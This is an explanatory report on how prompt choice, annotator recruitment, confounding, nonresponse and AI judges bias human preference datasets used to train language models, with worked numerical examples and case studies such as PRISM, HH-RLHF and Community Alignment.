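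It isn't possible to calculate exactly how much PRISM over-samples controversy, because its topics are subjects, while OpenAI's categories describe the kind of help a person wants. A question about abortion law, for example, could count as information-seeking. Comparing PRISM's topics with its participants' own past use of language models avoids this problem. Of the participants who had used a model before, 27% mentioned using one for programming and 37% for professional work, yet none of PRISM's 22 topics is about programming. Since these are the same people, the difference probably comes from the task they were given. The researchers had also told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, which would make requests for code or a long draft fairly pointless.

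Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to over-sample topics on which people disagree, which is a sensible way to study disagreement but was not meant to mirror everyday use. They found that the ranking of models changed with the type of conversation. A developer who trained on PRISM without reweighting the conversations would learn much more about how people like a chatbot to discuss religion than about how they like it to edit a letter.

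The usage data cover individual accounts and exclude enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. The mix of uses also changes quickly, with information-seeking rising from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use in about a year, according to the United Nations University. PRISM recruited only English speakers, while OpenAI reports that over half of active users now write mainly in another language.

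Broad categories may also be too coarse to use as weights. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It grouped each country's conversations by content as well as by the platforms' categories, and found between 36 topics (in Brazil) and 53 (in Pakistan). A developer could use a list like this to weight a prompt sample more finely, although people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

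### When the same person asks and judges

Users who write different prompts may also want different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a causal problem, treating the prompt and its two responses as the treatment, as in a drug trial, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. If people write their own prompts, a trait such as their profession can influence both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

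In their example, medical experts ask specialist questions and like technical answers, while laypeople do neither. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and experts write 90% of the specialist questions and 10% of the everyday ones. Experts choose the more technical reply 80% of the time and laypeople 20%, whatever the question. The data will then show 74% support for technical replies to specialist questions (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) and 26% for everyday ones. A reward model would learn that specialist questions call for technical replies, although neither group's preference depends on the kind of question. If many laypeople started asking specialist questions, the model would favor technical replies, which laypeople reject 80% of the time.

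Recording who is an expert helps only if both groups judge both kinds of question. This is the overlap condition. With C for the type of annotator, it requires

0 < P(prompt, response 1, response 2 | C = c) < 1

for every type c and every combination of texts. Taken literally, no dataset could meet it, because most prompts appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to the features of the texts that affect people's choices, such as topic, length and accuracy. Each type of annotator must have some chance of judging each combination of features. A reward model can then predict choices about new texts from earlier choices about texts with the same features, provided that it has identified all the features that matter.

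Overlap can also fail when annotators don't differ. Questions about work usually get formal replies, so the data may not show whether people who ask them want formality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with AI-scored responses from UltraFeedback, using a reward based on truthfulness and instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested reward models on pairs where each response was better on a different quality. Accuracy fell from 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated to 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

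Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment concerns confounding between prompts and annotators. It uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments that Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled. The extra labels made it possible to simulate annotators who care about helpfulness but judge attempts to provoke harmful replies, and annotators who care about harmlessness but judge requests for help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied the share in which the annotator's criterion matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original dataset).

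They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the criterion as an input. The basic version added it to the other inputs. A second version used a shared network to represent the text and a separate scoring component for each criterion. The adversarial version added a network trained to predict the criterion from the representation of the text, and penalised representations from which the criterion was easy to predict. The penalty discourages the model from relying on the type of prompt as a clue to what the annotator wants.

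| Share of training comparisons that match | Basic model, mismatched test cases | Adversarial model, mismatched test cases | Adversarial model, matched test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With complete confounding, the adversarial model was right 68.4% of the time on matched cases but barely better than chance on mismatched ones. A developer who tested it on more data of the original kind would see only the 68.4% figure. At that level of confounding, the adversarial model did slightly worse than the basic one despite its better architecture. When 10% of the training comparisons were mismatched, however, its accuracy on mismatched cases rose by 5.4 percentage points, about half the gain from removing the confounding entirely.

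The direction of the result is probably right, but the exact figures depend on an artificial setup. An AI produced the labels for the mismatched cases, and the criterion a real annotator uses is rarely recorded. Without that record, the reward model could not separate the two groups.

### Assigning prompts to annotators at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard. A developer could draw prompts from the logs, remove personal details, generate the responses, and then randomly assign the pairs to annotators. In the medical example, experts and laypeople would each judge half of the specialist questions, and support for technical replies would be 50% for both kinds of question. The two groups would still disagree, but this would no longer look like a difference between questions. Random assignment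 doesn't correct an unrepresentative pool of annotators or set of prompts, though.

The main objection is that people are often the best judges of answers to their own questions. Someone who asks how to deal with a confrontational coworker knows what they have already tried and can tell whether the advice would work in their office. A stranger has to guess, as InstructGPT's annotators did when they inferred what a prompt's author wanted. Strangers may also have no real opinion on a subject they would never have raised, and Ghafouri and colleagues' work suggests that such people answer anyway. Kirk and colleagues value free choice of topic partly because people know the needs of their own communities, but concede that it complicates controlled experiments and reduces statistical power.

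This argument is strong when applied to questions of taste and personal advice, but weaker for factual questions, because people usually ask those when they don't know the answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose knows why they need the drug but may not be able to tell which of two doses is correct.

Self-written prompts measure the preferences of the people who ask a given kind of question, while randomly assigned prompts measure those of the whole population. If experts keep asking 90% of the specialist questions, 74% is the right estimate of how often the people asking them will prefer a technical reply, and the 50% from random assignment is too low. The confounded estimate is wrong when the mix of people asking changes, or when the reply affects people who never ask, such as tenants who receive letters from their landlords.

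A developer can combine the designs by having people judge replies to their own prompts and to some prompts written by others. With two equally large groups, as in the HH-RLHF experiment, randomly reassigning 20% of the comparisons would mismatch about 10% of all comparisons, since half of the reassigned prompts would go to someone in the same group as the prompt's author. If both the author and the new annotator judged the reassigned pairs, the developer could see how often they disagree and on which kinds of question the author's knowledge matters.

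## Who the annotators are and how much each contributes

Recruitment determines who the annotators are, and assigning prompts at random only spreads the prompts evenly among them. Every comparison adds a term to the training loss, so annotators who label more comparisons count more.

### Two teams from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT but published only limited demographic data about them. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. 53% described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which *Decoding Alignment* misreports as the share based in Southeast Asia.

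OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. Instead, it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and considered the answers when choosing whom to hire. This is a weak substitute for recruiting members of those groups, since applicants rated their own ability. To test its models, the company also hired some people from the same vendors without screening them. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time and the screened annotators 73%, so the screening doesn't seem to have produced a more uniform group.

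*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic invited US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with its models and choose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If that share held for the whole public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons, they made an average of nearly 6,800 each.

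Anthropic read samples of these prolific workers' conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, expecting good writers to be good judges too. It did not select them for agreement with its researchers, which later turned out to be only about 63%. The regular team grew to around 30 people, including some hired through Upwork. Of the 28 who answered a demographic survey, 19 were white, one was Black and none was 55 or older. In a wider pool of workers, who mostly tried to provoke harmful replies, 16% of the 115 survey respondents were at least 55. Anthropic's dataset had more than 115 annotators in total. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives 115 as the total, but that is only the number of survey respondents in the wider pool.

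### How piecework turns speed into influence

About half of Anthropic's regular team came from MTurk, which pays per task, and half from Upwork, where the company could easily pay by the hour. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the week's comparisons, so the average MTurk worker had roughly four to six times the influence of the average Upwork worker. Anthropic attributes the imbalance to MTurk workers choosing to do more work and to a pay structure that rewarded quick conversations, but it doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed.

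Suppose ten fast annotators each make 30 comparisons an hour and ten slow ones each make 10. If the fast group prefers the more confident response 70% of the time and the slow group 40% of the time, that response will win 62.5% of the comparisons in the dataset. Counting each person equally would give 55%. The training loss gives each fast annotator three times the weight of a slow one, although nobody decided that it should.

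Anthropic's data don't show whether fast workers preferred different responses than slower workers did. There is some reason to expect this, because checking facts takes time, and people paid per task earn less if they stop to check. Anthropic told its workers not to reward false claims, but they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but faster people still make more comparisons per hour, and some work more hours. A cap on comparisons per person limits both effects. It also improves precision, because the developer learns less from many judgments by one person than from the same number by different people.

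### What developers disclose now

Developers have published little about more recent annotators. *Decoding Alignment* found no information on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

Research datasets are much better documented. The most detailed recent example is Community Alignment, which researchers mainly at Meta collected in 2025. They published the annotators' pay, workloads and demographics, and described where recruitment went wrong. These records don't cover the people who supply comparisons for Meta's commercial models or anyone else's.

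### Two samples by design

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. To get depth within countries, they recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. To get breadth across the world, they ran 33 separate studies in other countries, with quotas meant to give each world region a similar number of participants and, where possible, equal numbers of men and women. Everyone received £9 an hour and had the same quota of six conversations.

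The quotas could not make up for the shortage of workers in some places. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, and 91 of the 118 born in Africa came from South Africa. Nearly half of all participants lived in the UK or the US. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset still overrepresents white, Western and educated people.

Community Alignment is larger and covers fewer countries. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations. The busiest had 249 conversations with two to four comparisons in each, and so supplied at most about 1,000 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset. Anthropic's 20 most active annotators each supplied, on average, ten times that share of its dataset.

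Community Alignment sought annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education. It had no data on those users' ethnicity, so it aimed for the national distribution instead. Recruitment missed these targets. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Annotators also had to know some English, even if they judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, which made it harder to recruit people with less education. The researchers then ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were within 10% of the targets.

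### What quotas leave to chance

In a probability sample, the researcher draws people at random from a list, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. In a quota sample, the researcher decides how many people of each kind to include, such as 30 women under 35, and accepts volunteers until the places are full. Prolific's members have also chosen to join the website, so even when quotas give the sample the right number of young women, those women may not resemble others their age.

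Suppose heavy internet users make up 20% of every age group. If 70% of them prefer terse replies, compared with 40% of everyone else, then 46% of the population prefers terse replies. If heavy users make up 60% of an online panel in every age group, the panel's figure will be 58%. Matching the panel's age distribution to the census leaves the figure at 58%, because heavy users are still overrepresented within each age group.

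According to Kirk and colleagues, a pool needed at least 300 people for a statistical guarantee of representativeness. That guarantee can't cover traits outside the quotas, such as internet use or patience with online tasks. Even on the matched traits, they found some differences between the pool and recent census data, and they could only partly correct them.

Quotas still help when the matched traits are related to preferences. An age quota would have put people over 54 on Anthropic's regular team, which had none. But the developer has to know in advance which traits matter, and enough people with those traits have to be willing to take part.

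### Which models different people prefer

PRISM's second case study examines whether the choice of annotators changes which language model ranks first. Kirk and colleagues used the opening replies from 6,669 conversations with 1,246 participants, each of whom had equal numbers of unguided, values-related and controversial conversations. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models.

They converted the ratings into contests between models, treating scores within five points of each other as ties, and ranked the models by a random walk. The walk moves repeatedly from one model to another and is more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one. Models rank higher the more time the walk spends at them. Beating a strong model helps more than beating a weak one because the walk spends more time at strong models.

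The rankings changed with who took part and what they talked about. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

The regional results are hard to interpret because the groups are so small. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models had fairly similar chances of ranking first. With only 60 participants born in Asia, a model's fall of seven places could easily be due to chance. Participants from different regions also asked about different things, and balancing the three types of conversation removes only part of that difference. The rankings' sensitivity to small samples is better established than any particular regional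 preference, and arguably more worrying for a company with 40 annotators.

Kirk and colleagues also applied their method to data from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and some smaller open models did much better. The difference may be due to who participated, but PRISM also contains far more questions about religion and politics and far fewer about code. Response length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in PRISM's scores.

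### Who gains when one group chooses

The third case study measures how well a model chosen by a small group serves everyone else. Kirk and colleagues ran it separately on their UK and US samples. They drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, as well as panels of 100 people who were all male, all white or all at least 45 years old. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how well that model served the whole national sample, as well as people who were not male, not white or under 45.

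The two measures of welfare were a model's average rating and how often people rated it highest when it appeared among the opening replies. Drawing panels repeatedly showed the range of results each selection method could produce.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that served people worse. In the US, panels of 100 men also did worse for the population than panels of 100 people from the full sample. The panels from the full sample were at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

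Panels of 100 white people appeared to serve the US sample as a whole better than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off. Average welfare may have been higher because it depends mostly on white participants, whose preferences an all-white panel estimates with less noise. A developer who looked only at average welfare would prefer the all-white panel. To justify a representative one, the developer would also have to care about how minorities fare or who takes part in the decision.

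In the US sample, no model was the first choice most of the time. The best one came first 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others, well above the 25% expected by chance with four models.

The experiment covers choosing a finished model, which is simpler than training one. Its panels also came from the same few hundred people whose welfare it measured, and the minority groups were smaller still. The size of any difference therefore deserves little weight, but the result does show that the best sample for average welfare can differ from the best one for minority welfare.

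### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also trained models on different groups' feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, scoring each on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The prompt-response pairs came from a common set of 1,761, so the groups did not choose their own topics.

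Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These figures come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not differences of that size on the five-point scale.

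The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

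All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as improvements of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Feedback on one quality had no significant effect on the other. The differences are good evidence that the choice of annotators can affect a trained model, because the groups rated responses from the same set and supplied equal amounts of data.

The meaning of these differences is less clear. Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps these groups gave high ratings to more of the weak responses, so the models learned less from their data about what to avoid. Or the models may have learned a style that these groups consider emotionally aware but that GPT-4o-mini scores low. The AI scores agreed with human experts 85% of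 the time, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the experts might share the standard behind GPT-4o-mini's scores. Asking each group to rate every trained model would help show which explanation is right.

How disagreement was handled had a larger effect than which group gave the feedback. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating of each response. The gap of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between male and female feedback. Part of the gap might come from having more training examples, but averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per response just as majority voting does, still reduced toxicity by 0.229. A developer could therefore recruit a varied group and then lose much of the benefit by keeping only the majority's answer.

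### Disagreement within groups

Demographic groups are far from unanimous. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that women disagreed with each other about 62% as much as they would have if they had rated at random.

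*Cultivating Pluralism*, which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, also found that preferences along its two dimensions of values varied widely within each country. It found no significant variation between countries on the everyday prompts it tested. A developer who relied on recruiting equal numbers from each country to cover the main disagreements would have missed most of them.

Some of the disagreement within groups is probably noise. Each participant in the AAAI study rated only five responses, so the data can't separate a stable difference in standards from a careless click. PRISM has a few cases where people with different backgrounds asked the same question and their preferences still differed, but too few to measure how much of the variation is stable.

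Demographics can affect the outcome even if they explain little of the variation in people's choices. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer the first of two responses, and the groups are equally large. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variation, but a dataset from group A alone would favour the first response, and one from group B alone would favour the second. Balancing the groups fixes that problem. The other 99% of the variation is within the groups, which is a reason to recruit many people from each.

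### One judge for every comparison

A developer who relies on a single AI judge gives all the weight to one annotator. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early use of AI feedback at Anthropic, which kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used a language model's judgments for harmlessness.

| Source of comparisons | Number of judges | Average share of the data per judge |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | 0.03% |
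| PRISM | 1,396 people who had conversations | 0.07% |
| InstructGPT | About 40 people | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's most active workers in 2022 | About 20 people | 4% |
| One AI judge | 1 model | 100% |

A single judge can distort the data even if it prefers the same responses as the majority. Suppose 55% of people prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score difference of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. If an AI judge picks the majority's choice 95% of the time, the fitted difference is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. A slight preference looks nearly unanimous, and a language model trained on the scores will favour that response much more strongly. If the judge prefers the minority's choice, the scores also rank the two responses in the wrong order.

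AI labels can also contain unwarranted assumptions. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to sort participants' descriptions of their own ethnicity into broad categories. The model could categorize "american" as "white". After finding such errors, two of the researchers checked the categories by hand. In a preference dataset, a similar assumption could affect thousands of comparisons before anyone noticed it.

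Using several AI judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but it helps less if they share the same leanings. The 21 language models in *Cultivating Pluralism* leaned towards the same values in nearly all their English responses. That test examined how models write rather than how they judge, but it is a reason to doubt that 21 AI judges would vary nearly as much as 21 people.

Tests of AI judges often measure agreement with experts or researchers. GPT-4o-mini reached 85% agreement in the AAAI study, and the GPT-4o judge in *Cultivating Pluralism* matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. These figures show that the judges can apply a standard researchers have defined, but not whether the judges' unprompted preferences are closer to those of young or old people, or of Americans or Indians.

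### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models from 2023 with the opinions of social groups. One set of opinions came from 493 questions in Pew Research Center surveys in the US, and covered 60 overlapping groups, such as people aged 65 or over and people with incomes below $30,000. Another set came from PRISM's participants.

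Yang gave each reward model a survey question with each possible answer and recorded the scores. A softmax turned the scores into shares, as if the model were a population dividing its votes among the answers. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the alignment between a reward model and a group was

1 − (Wasserstein distance / (number of answers − 1))

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of votes that turns one set of shares into the other, where moving all the votes by one answer counts as 1. Yang averaged the distances over all the questions.

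The choice of reward model mainly affected the absolute level of alignment, which ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 against PRISM's participants as a whole. The models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was highest on the order of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views tended to rank low.

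This result would be surprising if reward models simply reproduced the opinions of highly educated annotators like those who worked on InstructGPT. A reward model's scores may also depend on the language model it was built from. Yang found no evidence that describing a target group in the prompt could steer reward models away from their biases, so asking one model to role-play many people is not a dependable substitute for recruiting them.

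The measure may explain part of the pattern, because it can give a higher score to a reward model with no preference than to one that favours a group's most popular answer. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a group choose the four answers to a question. A reward model that scores all four equally gives each a share of 25% and gets an alignment of 0.83. One that strongly favours the most popular answer, with shares of 2%, 3%, 10% and 85%, gets only 0.74. Yet training on the second reward model would lead a language model to give the group's most popular answer, while training on the first would not change which answer it gives.

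If several of the seven models give most answers similar scores, they will all appear closest to groups whose members are divided and furthest from groups whose members agree. This could help explain why people with strong political views repeatedly ranked low. Comparing each group's result with the result it would get from a model that scores all answers equally would show how much of the pattern remains unexplained.

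## Refusals, skipped questions, dropouts and filtered annotators

Even when developers recruit suitable annotators, some judgments may not reach the dataset. Some people decline the invitation, some skip prompts or leave halfway, and developers discard the work of annotators they consider careless. These missing judgments are all nonresponse, whether the annotator or the developer causes them. They always reduce precision, but they bias a result only when people's chance of answering is correlated with what they would have answered.

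### Why answering and answers go together

Eckman and colleagues trace this correlation to characteristics that can affect both whether a person takes part and which label they give. In their example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes is more likely than other people to accept a job labelling photos of possible violations, and to see a violation in an unclear photo. The labels will then contain too many violations, even though everyone labelled honestly.

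This bias arises only when the same characteristic affects both who takes the job and how they label. If cyclists liked the job but judged photos as everyone else does, having more of them would not bias the labels. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by recruiting people with other motives or by training annotators to apply one standard. Eckman and colleagues doubt that wider recruitment can produce anything close to a random sample, because many people have no interest in labelling data for AI. Training annotators to agree makes sense when they are labelling parked cars, but with preferences it would remove differences of opinion that the developer may want to measure. Weighting can also correct the bias, but only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that cause it.

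People who find chatbots tiresome may be less willing to spend an hour comparing chatbot replies. If they also prefer short, plain answers, the preference dataset will understate support for such answers.

### How a small correlation becomes a large error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that gives the exact size of the error. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) restates it in a form equivalent to

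error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × s

The error is the average answer among people who responded minus the average answer in the whole population. ρ is the correlation between whether a person responds (1 if they do, 0 if they don't) and the answer they would give, f is the fraction of the population that responds, and s is the standard deviation of answers in the population.

The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every sample, random or not. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between answering and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Answering is a variable that equals 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term.

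Suppose a product has a million users, split evenly between those who prefer response a and those who prefer response b. The developer's question gets answers from 1.1% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. The developer receives 10,000 answers, and 55% of them favour a. Since s is 0.5 and the middle term is 9.95, ρ is only about 0.01. A random sample of 100 people would typically be off by the same 5 points, so the 10,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 100. But the usual formula for a margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would give a margin of 1 point.

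Something similar happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), Valerie Bradley, Meng and four colleagues compared their estimates with the official counts of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. Even allowing for a 5% error in the official counts, the surveys were at least 14 and 11 points too high, respectively.

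Harvard (2021) reported that a poll by Axios and Ipsos with only 1,000 respondents came close to the CDC's figures. Its organisers balanced the sample by education, race and party, and lent tablets with internet access to people who were offline. The Facebook survey, by contrast, had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021, meaning its error was as large as would be expected from a random sample of that size. A random sample of nine people would typically miss by about 17 points.

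Larger surveys have done worse elsewhere too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, while one with a median of 2,700 overestimated it by 14. Surveys can also underestimate vaccination. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark and found that 24 significantly overestimated vaccination and five significantly underestimated it. Seven of the eight earliest surveys gave figures that were too low.

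*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the correlation ignores errors other than sampling bias. If some people falsely report having had a vaccine, for example, the calculation attributes the resulting error to who answered. The reply also stresses that the correlation can rise without any change in how people come to be in the sample. Similarly, in the example with a million users, if both groups answered ten times as often (11% and 9%), the error would still be 5 points, but ρ would rise from 0.01 to 0.03. The identity shows how small a correlation can ruin a large sample, but ρ is a poor measure of how selective the respondents are.

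Developers can't calculate ρ from the sample alone. Researchers could calculate it for vaccination because the CDC had counted the doses, but nobody has an official count of which chatbot responses people prefer. A developer can still work out how strong a correlation would overturn a result. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to turn an even split into an apparent majority.

Reluctant participants can offer some indication of what nonrespondents think. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026) used a 2024 US election survey in which roughly 65% of the people selected did not respond. They took a low rating of the interview as a sign of reluctance and extrapolated from reluctant respondents to people who never took part. This raised the estimated share of Americans not at all satisfied with life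 from 2% to 15%. For four of the eight questions, including one on the death penalty, they found no significant link between reluctance and the answer.

Lafférs and colleagues present the 15% figure as an illustration. It depends on the assumption that refusers resemble reluctant respondents but are more extreme. The contrast between questions is more informative because it suggests that nonresponse could badly distort some measured preferences, such as how warm a chatbot should sound, while barely affecting others in the same dataset.

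### Skipped comparisons and discarded ties

An annotator who takes part may still have no preference on a particular pair. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 30 prefer response a, 10 prefer response b, and 60 have no preference. If everyone must choose and those 60 pick at random, a wins 60% of the comparisons. If those 60 can skip the pair instead, and do, a wins 75%, and the fitted difference in Bradley–Terry scores rises from 0.41 to 1.10.

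The 75% measures support for a among people with an opinion, while the 60% also depends on how many people have none. But people without an opinion may not choose at random. If three quarters of the 60 people without an opinion clicked on b because it was longer, a would fall to 45% and lose, although most people with a preference chose it.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it gives people an excuse not to think, and others think having no opinion is a valid answer. Eckman and colleagues cite a labelling experiment that offered the option to half the annotators. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators marked themselves as uncertain more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also struggled with those kinds.

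These early results suggest that the option does little harm and can provide useful information, but they may not apply to questions about values. Ghafouri and colleagues cite opinion-survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

Ties raise a similar problem because many comparison screens let annotators rate two responses as equally good, but the basic Bradley–Terry loss has no term for a tie. A developer can count each tie as half a win for each response or discard it. If 30 annotators prefer response a, 20 prefer response b and 50 call it a tie, a's win rate is 55% if ties count as half wins and 60% if they are discarded. When only one pair of responses is compared, discarding ties exaggerates the leader's margin but can't change who leads.

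With several pairs, it can change the ranking. Suppose the dataset compares a and b with a third response, c, but never with each other.

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate with ties as half wins | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| b against c | 18 | 2 | 80 | 58% | 90% |

Counting ties as half wins puts *a* slightly ahead of *b*. Discarding them puts *b* far ahead, because the few people who notice a difference between *b* and *c* nearly all prefer *b*. Discarding ties also leaves only 20 of the 100 comparisons between *b* and *c*, so a reward model that can't fit all the data will give that pair less weight.

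Discarding ties also gives more influence to decisive people. If two groups judge the same number of pairs, but one calls half of them ties and the other calls none, the more decisive group supplies two thirds of the remaining comparisons.

### Who came back to PRISM

PRISM lost 104 of its 1,500 participants between the opening survey and the first conversation. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited participants to a new experiment that took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour, and recruited 530 of the original 1,500 (35%).

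The returners resembled the original sample in gender, education and ethnicity, but differed in age. The share aged 18 to 24 fell from 19.8% to 14.9%, while the share aged 55 to 64 rose from 13.1% to 18.1%. Two years of ageing could explain some of the fall, but hardly the rise. Return rates also varied by region of birth. Of participants born in Africa, 49 out of 118 returned (42%), compared with 14 out of 60 born in Asia (23%).

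This comparison sets returners against the whole original sample, which includes them, so differences look smaller than they would against non-returners alone. By subtraction, people born in Asia made up 2.6% of returners and 4.7% of non-returners. The comparison also covers only demographics, and people of the same age and region can want different things from a chatbot. PRISM has better information about its missing participants than most surveys do. It recorded ratings from nearly everyone in 2023, so researchers could check whether the people who later returned had rated the models differently from those who did not.

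The experiment compared an ordinary Llama model with three alternatives: one trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, one that also learned each participant's individual preferences, and one given a written description of the participant. When participants picked their favourite opening reply, they chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%.

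These figures describe the third of the sample that agreed to another AI study. Of this group, 76% used language models more often than in 2023, and 4% used them less. People who had tried chatbots and given up on them probably had less reason to take part again. Their absence could make models trained on PRISM look more popular than they would be among everyone who supplied the ratings.

Without assumptions about the missing people, a developer can draw only very broad conclusions from the data. If 60% of the 530 returners preferred a certain response, support among all 1,500 people could be anywhere from 21% (if no non-returner preferred it) to 86% (if every non-returner did). Neither extreme is plausible, but the developer needs evidence about non-returners to narrow the range.

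### Simulated people as substitutes

A developer might try to fill in missing answers by having a language model simulate the people who didn't give them. Kirk and colleagues tested this on people whose real answers they had. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, stated values and description of ideal AI behaviour, and asked it to rank the same four models. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations, and in the other, it held its own in the participant's place.

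To see how much agreement was possible, each person's ranking of four models was compared with their own ratings of the same models. The two had the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

| Judge | Favourite matches the participant's ranking | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
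| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

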